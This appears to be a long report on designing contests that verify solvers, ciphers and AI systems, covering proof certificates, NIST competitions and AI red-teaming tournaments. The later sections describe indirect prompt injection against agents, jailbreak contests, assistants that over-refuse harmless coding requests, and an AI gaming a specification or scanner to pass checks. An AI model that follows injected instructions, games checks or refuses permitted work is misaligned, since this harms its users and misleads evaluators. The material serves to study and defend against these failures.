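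The first line of the proof is "*a*". To check it, a program assumes that *a* is false. Condition 1 then forces *b* to be true and condition 2 forces it to be false, so *a* must be true. The second line is the conclusion that the formula contradicts itself. With *a* true, condition 3 forces *b* to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false, which completes the proof. Real proofs can have millions of lines, but checking them is just as mechanical.

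The checker also has to be correct. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* lets entrants choose among three checkers, and the organisers provide versions whose last step is a formally verified program. The SAT Competition's *Quickstart Guide for Boolean Satisfiability (SAT) Proof Logging* (2026) describes one version, in which VeriPB rewrites the entrant's proof in a more restricted form and a second program, CakePB, checks the result. VeriPB is complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because a faulty rewrite should fail the final check.

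The SAT Competition (2026) still ranks solvers by average running time, counting an unsolved problem as twice the time limit. But since each answer comes with evidence, the organisers can use problems whose answers they don't know. They require every Main track team to submit 20 new problems, at least ten of which must be neither too easy nor too hard for the team's own solver.

The organisers introduced compulsory proofs slowly. The SAT Competition (2011) had a separate track for certified answers. The SAT Competition (2013) accepted three proof formats, and according to the SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), every entrant chose a format based on the method in the example. The organisers settled on a single format in 2014 but did not extend the requirement to everyone in the Main track until 2020 (SAT Competition, *Certified UNSAT*, 2020). By then they had dropped an older kind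 of proof that entrants found too complicated to produce and too large to store. A sponsor who wants certificates could likewise start with an optional track and see which format entrants can manage before making proofs compulsory.

Other contests now have similar rules. The PB26 competition (2026), for a related kind of solver, also uses VeriPB and CakePB. In SMT-COMP (2025), solvers can earn points by finding a subset of conditions that contradict each other, but they get nothing if no solver can verify the contradiction.

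### How sure an entrant must be

If a contest does not demand a certificate, it has to rely on the penalty for errors. As with doubtful patches, an answer is worth submitting only if its chance of being right is above *c*/(*g* + *c*), where *g* is what a right answer earns and *c* is what a wrong one costs. SV-COMP, a contest for tools that verify software, and VNN-COMP, a contest for tools that verify neural networks, give these thresholds:

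| Answer | Points if right | Points lost if wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP: the program has the property | 2 | 32 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP: the program violates it | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| VNN-COMP: either answer | 10 | 150 | 93.75% |

These penalties are severe by the standards of most contests, yet a tool that is wrong once in 20 answers would still gain points on average by answering. Raising the break-even accuracy to 99.9% would require deducting 999 times as many points for a wrong answer as a right one earns, and a single bug could then wipe out a good tool's score.

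Requiring a certificate deters guessing without such an extreme penalty. If a checker accepts evidence for only a fraction *q* of an entrant's right answers, the threshold rises to *c*/(*qg* + *c*). An entrant that guesses without evidence has *q* = 0, so it can never gain.

### Witnesses for programs: SV-COMP

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a contest with 36,402 tasks based on C programs and 1,731 based on Java. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as "no integer ever overflows", and the organisers already know whether the program satisfies it.

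For many tasks, a tool must also submit a witness, a file of evidence for its answer. If the program violates the property, the witness describes how to make it fail. If the program has the property, the witness can contain facts that help another program, called a validator, redo the proof. Suppose a loop adds one to a counter until the counter reaches 1,000. The witness might include the fact that the counter never exceeds 1,000, which is enough to rule out an overflow. The validator then checks that this is true at the start and stays true each time the loop repeats. Finding the right fact is often the hard part of a proof, so checking the witness is easier than producing the original proof.

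When the rules require a witness, a right answer earns points only if at least one validator confirms it. In the largest category, the runner-up, ESBMC-kind, lost the points for 2,456 right answers, a quarter of its total, because of this rule. It finished 1,829 points behind the winner, CPAchecker, which had only 365 unconfirmed answers. The rule may therefore have decided first place, but the contest weights its subcategories, so these counts aren't enough to tell.

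The best tools make far fewer errors than the penalty alone would require. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs, gave about 17,300 answers and got 10 wrong. Infer, a bug-finding tool that no team currently supports in the contest, scored −131,447 in the largest category. It lost about nine points per task, which means that, after weighting, it answered more than a quarter of the tasks wrongly.

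For some kinds of task, such as those about memory safety, the organisers don't require a witness for a claim that a program is correct, because suitable formats or validators don't yet exist. Leaving aside the categories that combine all C tasks, medal winners made 42 false claims of correctness, all in memory safety, concurrency and Java, where such a claim needed no confirmed witness. These tasks may be harder, but they are also where developers have least reason to make their tools produce checkable evidence. One new tool, iekke, came third in concurrency despite 66 wrong answers, which included both false claims of correctness and false alarms. It lost about 1,400 points for them before weighting, more than the 1,202 that separated it from first place.

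Validators make mistakes too. MetaVal confirmed 17 wrong witnesses in one category, and UAutomizer, which also competes as a validator, rejected 338 correct ones in another. The organisers decide most of these cases by a vote among validators, so the counts may be slightly off. A validator's mistake can't make a wrong answer count as right, though, because the organisers also compare each answer with the known result.

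The one category with cash prizes, a small set of concurrency tasks sponsored by Huawei, had a weaker rule. SV-COMP (2026) made tools submit witnesses where a format existed, but gave points whether or not a validator confirmed them. The prizes were €3,000, €1,500 and €500, and the third went to a tool that scored 1 point out of a possible 123. A program that never answered would have scored zero, ahead of several active tools with negative scores.

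### Claims that need no proof: VNN-COMP

A typical VNN-COMP problem consists of an image, a neural network that labels it, and the question of whether any small change to the pixels could change the label. A tool answers that the property holds (no such change exists) or that it is violated. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool claiming a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool claiming that the property holds doesn't have to supply a proof. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept the claim unless another tool finds a counterexample.

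This makes the penalty less certain than it looks. If a tool has a chance *p* of being right, and rivals have a chance *d* of finding any counterexample that exists, the average gain from answering "holds" is

10 − 160 · *d* · (1 − *p*)

The threshold is 93.75%, as in the table, when rivals always find the counterexample, and 87.5% when they find it half the time. If *d* is below 1/16, answering "holds" always raises a tool's expected score, even if the tool has no information about whether the property holds.

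The 2026 results imply that a program that always answered "holds" would have scored about 475 points in the main track, ahead of two of the 13 real tools. The track had 24 problem sets, and the best tool on each one earned 100 points. On four sets no tool found any counterexample, so the program would have earned full marks there. The other sets would have added about 75 points.

One of those four sets tests small vision transformers, image networks of the same general type as language models. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in the set, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may be a real advance, but a program that always answered "holds" would have scored the same. The people who proposed the set had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, and warned that it might not expose faulty tools.

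Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's behaviour and answers "holds" if the sampled outputs appear to rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It gave 204 accepted answers of this kind and only two wrong answers in total, so the method was well worth using under these rules.

The organisers partly compensate with problem sets designed to catch errors. In one set, the proposer built each network so that the right answer is known in advance. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple got 14 answers wrong on that set. Another set contains counterexamples that are hard to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems there, more than any other tool, but lost first place on that set because it gave one wrong answer. It still won the contest overall.

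Errors lowered NeuralSAT's score more. It solved 89% of the 1,080 problems in a sentence-classification set, but got 86 wrong and scored zero on the set. If it had left those 86 unanswered, it would have gained about 89 points and overtaken PyRAT for third place by about one point.

The penalty for an error also varies with the size of the set. One wrong answer takes about 1.4 points off a tool's score on the sentence problems, but 83 points on a set with only 18 problems. A score on any set can't fall below zero, so a tool that has reached zero can make further errors without losing more points. A sponsor could avoid both flaws by applying one penalty to the total score.

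Agate, a new tool by a single developer, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers and scored zero. The developer traced part of this to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and has since fixed it and added tests. The rule exposed a real fault, since a tool that reports a flaw is of little use if it gives the wrong input to reproduce it. In the previous contest, which had the same points and penalties, one of the eight teams withdrew during the evaluation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The scoring was not necessarily the reason.

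### How large the networks are

Tools can now verify much larger networks than early tools could. One standard set of problems involves networks with about 13,000 parameters that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of these problems originally took days to solve, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per problem.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for the largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGGNet16 with 138 million parameters. But it could not settle 77 of the 200 problems set for the vision transformers, which have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The largest language models are thousands of times bigger than VGGNet16.

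### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone has written down. A payroll program proved to always finish and never overflow may still pay everyone the wrong amount.

The properties proved for neural networks are especially narrow. For the vision transformers, a tool had to show that one particular image keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. The proof would not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes some pixels far more than that, or a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

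Making a network easier to verify can also make it worse at its task. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier, trained to resist small changes of up to 2/255, that labelled 84% of a common set of photographs correctly and whose label was provably stable for 66%. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57% correctly, and its label was provably stable for 35%. A sponsor who requires this kind of certificate should therefore score accuracy as well.

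A proof may also describe a slightly different system from the one people run. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Until 2026, VNN-COMP allowed small violations of a problem's limits, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as right. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that produced the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that gave the opposite answer don't lose any.

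Finally, checking takes time. A SAT checker has to rework every line, so a long proof can take longer to check than it took to find. In SV-COMP 2026, the validators used 8 years of processor time, almost as much as the 9 years used by the verification tools. This was mostly because the organisers ran every suitable validator on every witness, 24 million runs in all. The average run took about 10 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a verification tool. A sponsor who needs only one confirmation could stop after the first and use much less processor time.

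SV-COMP has also shifted some of the work to entrants. It cut the time limit for validating a claim of correctness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage tools to produce evidence that is easy to check. Another option is to check each step while the solver is still working. SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026) announces a method that does this for solvers that run on many machines.

### Proofs and tools written by AI

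The objection that proofs are too much work for entrants is weakening now that AI systems can write long formal proofs that checkers accept. AI systems can also write the verification tools. Two people built Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and had no wrong answers, while the winner had one.

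That is an impressive result, but 1,947 of Vibecheck's answers were claims that a property holds, and the contest checked them only by seeing whether another tool could find a counterexample. With a machine-checkable proof for each claim, nobody would need to trust Vibecheck's code, which an AI wrote and its developers may not have read closely. Ladner and colleagues call compulsory proofs a longer-term goal, and several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have published ways to produce them. Until proofs are compulsory, the organisers could give 10 points for a "holds" answer with a checked proof and 2 for one without.

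A sponsor could ask for working software and a proof that it meets a published specification, in a form that a proof checker such as Lean accepts. Judges would not need to read the proof or know whether a person or an AI wrote it, but they would need to read the specification very carefully. If it requires only that a sorting program return its output in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

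An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept is likely to find gaps in the specification. The sponsor should therefore write the specification itself, freeze it before the contest, and reject any proof that adds assumptions. Before freezing it, the sponsor could pay people to find useless programs that satisfy it.

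## Testing robustness by letting others attack

Nobody has proved mathematically that the ciphers protecting the internet are secure. People trust them largely because experts have studied the published designs for years and failed to break them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run competitions based on this kind of evidence since 1997, and contests for AI systems now use similar methods.

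### Years of public attack

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1997, NIST announced a competition for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to replace DES, a 1970s cipher whose keys had become too short. Entrants had to publish their designs in full. Attackers eventually learn how any widely used cipher works, so its security has to depend on the key alone.

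Fifteen designs entered the first round, and anyone, including rival designers, could try to break them. Researchers publicly broke five within a year. NIST then picked five finalists, took comments for about nine months, and in 2000 chose Rijndael, a design by two Belgian cryptographers.

NIST didn't pay for the attacks, but researchers who break a candidate can publish a paper about it, and a designer who breaks a rival's cipher removes a competitor. Cryptographers count an attack as a success if it needs less work than the designers claimed, even when that work is far beyond any real computer, so a candidate can lose support long before anyone could read a message encrypted with it.

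NIST used the same method to choose SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of files, in 2012. In its report on that competition, NIST thanks outside cryptographers for analysing the candidates' security and speed. Since 2016, it has run a competition for "post-quantum" algorithms, which should resist attack by future quantum computers.

### Choosing the faster cipher

NIST's call for AES designs put security first and efficiency second. NIST's final report rated the security margin of Rijndael, the winner, as "adequate" and that of Serpent, the runner-up, as "high". The only drawbacks it listed for Serpent concerned performance. In effect, the ciphers had to meet a minimum standard of security, and speed decided the contest among those that did.

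The choice has held up well. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher in a quarter of a century. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by an AI model, that works only on a version of AES cut from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it requires the attacker to have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which is impossible in practice.

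The competition missed another weakness. NIST and Rijndael's designers had said the cipher was not vulnerable to attackers who measure how long encryption takes. Researchers later showed that many software versions were vulnerable, and extra rounds would not have protected them. Analysts had mostly attacked the design on paper. A sponsor who wants robust products also has to let people attack the finished software or hardware.

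### How speed contests reduce safety margins

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who organised a later competition called CAESAR, argues that comparing speeds pushes designers towards weak ciphers. Within one family of ciphers, the versions with shorter keys and fewer rounds are faster and easier to break, so a contest judged only on speed would select the weakest version. Organisers usually respond by setting a minimum level of security, but designers then have a reason to stay close to that minimum, having seen Serpent lose with nearly twice as many rounds as seemed necessary.

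A narrow margin matters because some attacks take many years to find. Bernstein gives a simple calculation. Suppose researchers break 10% of designs within three years and another 1% later. If a competition lasts three years and picks a survivor at random, the winner's chance of being breakable is at least

0.01 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1%

These figures are illustrative, and he thinks someone should collect the real ones. If fast designs are more likely than slow ones to be broken late, picking the fastest survivor raises the risk further. He accepts that the opposite could be true, because a fast design lets users add rounds and still meet their speed requirements, which could make them safer overall.

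Bernstein designs ciphers that compete on speed, so he has a stake in this debate. He does not want to abolish competitions, and says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without one. His main complaint is that organisers and designers give too little weight to caution. He suggests imagining a contest in which every cipher must have twice as many rounds as it seems to need.

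The table applies that rule to the two AES ciphers. It uses the minimum round counts proposed by Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, and the best times reported on a Pentium processor of the period. The last column assumes that time rises in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Cipher | Proposed minimum rounds | Rounds submitted | Processor cycles per block | Cycles with twice the minimum rounds |
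|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | 8 | 10 | 320 | 512 |
| Serpent | 17 | 32 | 800 | 850 |

Rijndael would still have been faster on that processor, but it would have had 16 rounds instead of 10. A rule like this could have given users a safer standard without changing the winner. Serpent did better in specialised hardware, so it might have won a contest that gave more weight to hardware.

Someone may also want the winner to be weak. According to a declassified history of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the agency helped IBM strengthen DES against every attack except brute force (trying every key). It also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which made brute force 256 times easier than with 64.

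For CAESAR, Bernstein required each team to explain its design choices, analyse how someone could hide a weakness in the cipher, and declare that it had not hidden one. A dishonest team could still sign the declaration but would need to give the experts a convincing reason for each odd choice.

### Candidates that fell late

Two post-quantum candidates failed in 2022, after years of review. Early that year, the cryptographer Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of seven third-round finalists, in about a weekend on a laptop. In July, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. SIKE's underlying method dated from 2011, and supporters had advertised it as "a decade unscathed". Within weeks, researchers had broken it in about an hour on a laptop. A later version of the attack broke SIKE's largest and supposedly safest keys in 11 seconds.

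The competition worked in both cases, because NIST had not made either candidate a standard. But the failures also show how weak a clean record can be as evidence. SIKE had been breakable since it was designed, and a hostile government could have found the attack before 2022 and kept it secret. SIKE also did not face full-time attack during the ten years it survived, because there are few experts and they had many other candidates to study.

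### When the attackers improve

A candidate's record also depends on what attackers could do at the time. HAWK, a candidate in another NIST competition, for post-quantum digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it in about 60 hours, with some guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

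Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. But users would have to double its key size to regain the security its designers promised, and small keys were much of its appeal.

Anthropic says the attack cost roughly $100,000. NIST had no way to buy such a result when it started the competition. An organiser with 15 candidates could now spend that much attacking each one, for a total of $1.5 million, repeat the exercise whenever a much stronger model appears, and publish what each attempt involved. This budget would not guarantee a result, because Anthropic's figure comes from attacks that worked and the average search may cost more.

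Checking the results can take longer than finding them. Anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovers a key. The attack on shortened AES can't be run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a method the model had found in about a week. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, also distinguishes between attacks that can be checked by running them and attacks that can't. It adds that a machine-checked proof can help with the second kind, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Contest organisers could save their judges much of this work by asking attackers, wherever possible, to demonstrate the attack on a smaller version of the design.

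The winners of past competitions need the same scrutiny. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens, in theory, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the algorithm is slower than known attacks against the versions in use. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking those versions would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. NIST had also chosen a backup, HQC, that relies on different mathematics. Other sponsors could also pick two winners that are unlikely to share a flaw.

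In a more serious announcement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The faults are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and say that they do not affect the post-quantum standards.

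They named no algorithms but urged everyone to move faster to the post-quantum standards, which replace older methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. The weaknesses are therefore probably in those older methods, which did not come out of NIST's competitions. If so, the weaknesses show that a flaw can go unnoticed through decades of use and study, but they are not evidence that the competitions failed.

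Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks the timing is fortunate because the world is already replacing these methods. If AI systems attack the new algorithms now and fail, people will have more reason to trust those algorithms.

### Attackers and defenders in one contest

AI models are often replaced within a year, so a contest can't test them through decades of attacks. Amazon compressed the process into a few tournaments. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between ten university teams. Five built automated attackers, and five tried to make an AI coding assistant safe. All the defenders started with the same model, which Amazon had built for the contest so that attackers could not study a public copy.

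In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defender. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. A program scanned the code for known kinds of flaw, and panels of three security experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with a cyberattack.

An assistant that refuses every request would never write unsafe code. To stop teams from winning this way, the organisers also tested each assistant on harmless tasks and scored it by

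score = *D* × (*U*/100)⁴

*D* is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant resisted attack. *U* is the assistant's usefulness as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100 so that teams could not earn points by making the model better at ordinary coding. An assistant that refuses everything has a *U* of about zero, so it scores about zero.

The results of the first tournament, in January 2025, show how strict this was:

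| Rank | Attacks resisted | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 100.0 | 90.1 |
| 2 | 75.1% | 91.9 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 50.3% | 100.0 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 87.1% | 74.7 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 41.4% | 82.6 | 19.2 |

The fourth-placed team resisted more attacks than all but one of its rivals, but its defence reduced the model's usefulness by a quarter, which cut the team's score by more than two-thirds. Teams adapted, and by the third tournament every defender kept at least 95% of the original usefulness.

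Raising usefulness to the fourth power also limits what a team can gain from caution. Suppose an assistant resists 80% of attacks. Making it resist every attack would raise its score only if it kept at least 94.6% of its usefulness, because 0.946⁴ is about 0.8. A lower power would allow a larger loss, up to 20% with a power of one. Organisers can choose the power by working backwards from the loss of usefulness they would accept in a real product.

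This formula works only if the harmless tasks resemble the requests that a cautious assistant might refuse. The organisers included innocent questions about malware and programming tasks disguised to look like attacks, but they struggled to write new ones fast enough as the attackers changed their methods. Sahai and colleagues recommend that attackers write harmless tasks too. An attacker could earn points for an innocent request that the assistant wrongly refuses as well as for a harmful one that it answers.

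### An average can hide the strongest attacker

Amazon ranked defenders by their average result against all five attackers. In the third tournament, one attacker was far better than the others:

| Defender's rank | Average success rate of attacks | Strongest attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 44.5% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 83.5% |

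The best attacker succeeded against the top-ranked assistant three times as often as the average attacker. A real criminal can copy the best method, so the last column is closer to what a buyer needs to know. The third-placed defender would have come first in a ranking by that column. But each figure in that column is based on only 200 conversations, and luck could explain the six-point gap between the two assistants.

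Of the 250 conversations the third-placed defender lost, 119 were listed as failures, apparently because of technical faults. Excluding those, attacks succeeded in 14.9% of its conversations, about the same rate as against the winner. As in the AI Cyber Challenge, the score combined reliability and security, so the ranking alone does not separate them.

The assistants improved much more at refusing to help with cyberattacks than at writing secure code. Each tournament had 5,000 conversations. The assistants helped with cyberattacks in 587 of them in the first tournament and 178 in the third, while the number of conversations in which they wrote flawed code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039. Attackers had shifted their effort towards flawed code, so the assistants may have improved more than these figures show. Refusing doesn't solve the problem of flawed code, because the user has usually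 asked for something legitimate and the assistant has to write it correctly.

Some of the improvement in the code may be specific to the contest. One team trained its assistant with rewards that came partly from the scanner Amazon used for scoring. That is a sensible way to remove flaws the scanner can detect, but it doesn't train the assistant to avoid flaws the scanner misses. The organisers could have guarded against this by using a different scanner in the final or having experts read a random sample of the code.

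Attackers could also take a shortcut by finding one successful attack and repeating it 200 times. The organisers therefore multiplied each attacker's success rate by a measure of how much its successful conversations differed from one another. The measure compared wording, so a paraphrase of an old attack could count as new. Most attackers scored above 90 out of 100, and the measure rarely affected the rankings. Experts could instead group successful attacks by the underlying weakness and pay for each weakness once.

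Repeated tournaments also gave attackers a reason to save their best methods for the final. Defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, which made models safer but meant that a successful attacker helped its opponents prepare for the next round. Sahai and colleagues suggest holding tournaments more often and ranking teams by a weighted average of their results in all of them.

For the final, eight expert judges ran their own attacks on the assistants, checked their usefulness, and reviewed a sample of the automated attacks before choosing the winners. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, the best attackers, from Purdue University, and the best defenders, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, each won $250,000, and the runners-up on each side won $100,000.

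Each of the ten teams had also received $250,000 in sponsorship, so almost four-fifths of the $3.2 million in cash did not depend on results. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* set out a second contest, from December 2025 to October 2026, with the same sponsorship and another $700,000 in prizes. Amazon changed the task to building and extending complete web applications, which gives defenders more work that they must do both well and safely.

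### Inviting the public to attack

Other organisers leave out the defending teams and pay people to attack existing AI models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs the largest series of such contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest in which participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. Agents can act as well as talk, so a successful attack can cause an agent to disclose private records or make a payment.

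Gray Swan later ran a contest on indirect prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models from nine developers. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 conversations, 67,634 formal submissions and 8,648 successful attacks.

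The success rate is 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of conversations. The rates differ because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it. Neither rate measures how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, where most emails contain no attack. Both also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If each submission had an independent 12.8% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The real attempts were not independent, since people learned as they went and some models may have been much harder targets than others.

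The organisers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models. Otherwise, attackers might have targeted a famous model, or one they thought was weak, more than the others. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models to make the comparison fairer, but this makes the results less useful to a customer who would leave it on.

A small change in what counts as a successful attack can also change a contest's results a lot. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on ten models and five published defences. To win, an attack had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish the user's. This standard is demanding, and it favours attacks that a user is less likely to notice because the requested work also gets done. The paper's main results count only the attacker's task, which gives a higher success rate from the same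 attempts. Stronger attacks got past the defences, which their developers had reported as effective.

The same contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and a competitor could take over the prize by submitting a shorter one. This keeps people working on a problem that somebody has already solved, but much of their effort goes into shortening known attacks. A sponsor who wants to find new faults would do better to pay for each distinct fault.

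OpenAI took that approach in August 2025 with a $500,000 Kaggle contest to find previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Each team could submit up to five flaws, and judges then compared the submissions. The limit encouraged teams to choose their best findings, but it also made the number of reported flaws a poor measure of how many the model had.

These contests now run regularly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan ran its prompt-injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with partners that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and US and UK government institutes. Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week public contest in which participants attacked agents in the form that customers use. Regular contests let developers see whether a new model is harder to attack, if the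 attackers are about as skilled each time.

### Paying attackers or paying defenders

A sponsor who pays attackers gets a list of faults, with evidence for each. This is a good use of money if a developer is ready to fix them. However, the list does not show how many faults remain undiscovered, and the contest gives nobody in it a reason to fix the ones that were found.

A sponsor who pays defenders gets a stronger system, but that system may resist only the attacks its builders have seen. Amazon's assistants became more resistant to attacks from previous tournaments, but the best attacker in the third tournament still beat each assistant in more than a third of their conversations.

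With either arrangement, failed attacks are evidence only about the attackers who took part, and a stronger attacker might still succeed. If a $100,000 prize for breaking a system goes unclaimed for a year, the sponsor has some evidence that finding a break would cost more than that. The evidence is worthless if few capable people heard of the prize, or if they could sell the break to a criminal for $1 million.

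The two kinds of payment work best in sequence. Attackers could first search for faults, and defenders would then have a fixed period to repair them. The sponsor would then freeze the systems and hire new attackers who had not shared their methods with the defenders. Results from this last stage would be better evidence of robustness than earlier results. The sponsor should reserve some of the prize money for it, because contests tend to spend most of their budget before the systems are finished.

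### Publishing attacks without helping criminals

NIST's competitions can publish every attack immediately because few people, if any, rely on a candidate before it becomes a standard. Even so, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026, a month before publishing it. Contests on AI models that millions of people use are more dangerous. Gray Swan adds successful attacks to open benchmarks, which helps developers test their models, but an attack that works on one model may also work on others that nobody has fixed. Amazon reduced the risk by using an unreleased model and having programs, rather than members of the public, hold the conversations.

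Withholding details also has drawbacks. Before the joint statement of 5 December, rumours spread that AI companies had broken the encryption used by banks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, attributes the increasingly dire speculation to the lack of detail, which continued even after the US government issued its own warning. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders must take much of their account on trust.

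Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and points out that a mathematical breakthrough need not break any system in use. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, defends the research itself, arguing that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. These positions are compatible, because researchers can keep looking for weaknesses while delaying publication of the details that would let someone exploit them.

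A contest can settle most of this in its rules, before anyone finds a fault. Entrants would agree to report each fault privately and not to sell it. The organisers would tell the developer at once, publish the number and severity of the faults when the contest ends, and release the details after a fixed repair period. Some faults, such as a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher, can't be repaired quickly. For those, the organisers could appoint independent experts in advance, like the review group that assessed Anthropic's November result, to examine the full evidence, confirm the fault's severity and decide when publication is safe.

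## Rewarding human oversight and the detection of hidden faults

Oversight is hard to score because it depends on people as well as the system they are watching. Sponsors have mostly paid for things easier to judge: behaviour that people prefer, the discovery of planted faults, ideas for making AI systems answer honestly, and new safety tests.

### Behaviour that people prefer

BASALT, held in 2021 and 2022, was a contest to train software agents to play Minecraft. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of animals, and build a house that suited a village without damaging the village. A program can't easily score a scenic picture, so the organisers supplied no scoring program. They gave teams recordings of people doing the tasks and hoped to encourage training from human feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons.

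To rank agents in the MineRL BASALT competition, the organisers showed judges two videos at a time and asked which agent had done the task better. A rating system turned thousands of these choices into a score for each agent on each of the four tasks, and the organisers averaged each agent's scores. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) expected this evaluation to cost about $100 per submission.

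Teams could write an agent's behaviour by hand. The organisers reasoned that nobody restricts how real systems are built, so they banned only one technique, taking extra information from inside the game. They hoped that four different tasks would make general methods more attractive than hand-coding. The 2022 rules, in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, explicitly allow teams to use hard-coded rules to move the player. By contrast, the research track of a sister contest, MineRL Diamond, banned manually specified actions, according to AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules*.

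### Hand-written routines won both years

The 2021 winner, KAIROS, combined a trained navigation program with routines written by its engineers. A classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised things such as caves and animals. In the cave task, a script ended the attempt once the classifier gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that none of the top teams used live human feedback. The third-placed team trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, but the team ran short of time and generated the preferences automatically, for instance by always preferring a human's clip to an agent's. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out.

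KAIROS won because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks alone, it would have come fourth. The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers thought that repeating the judging might have changed their order.

For 2022, the organisers gave every team a model from OpenAI that could already move around in Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

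| Entrant | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Trained image recognition, with hand-written scripts | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from similar moments in the recordings | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitating the recordings | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | Learning from the recordings and people's comparisons of videos | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | Aimed to learn from similar comparisons | −0.38 |
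| Random actions | | −1.35 |

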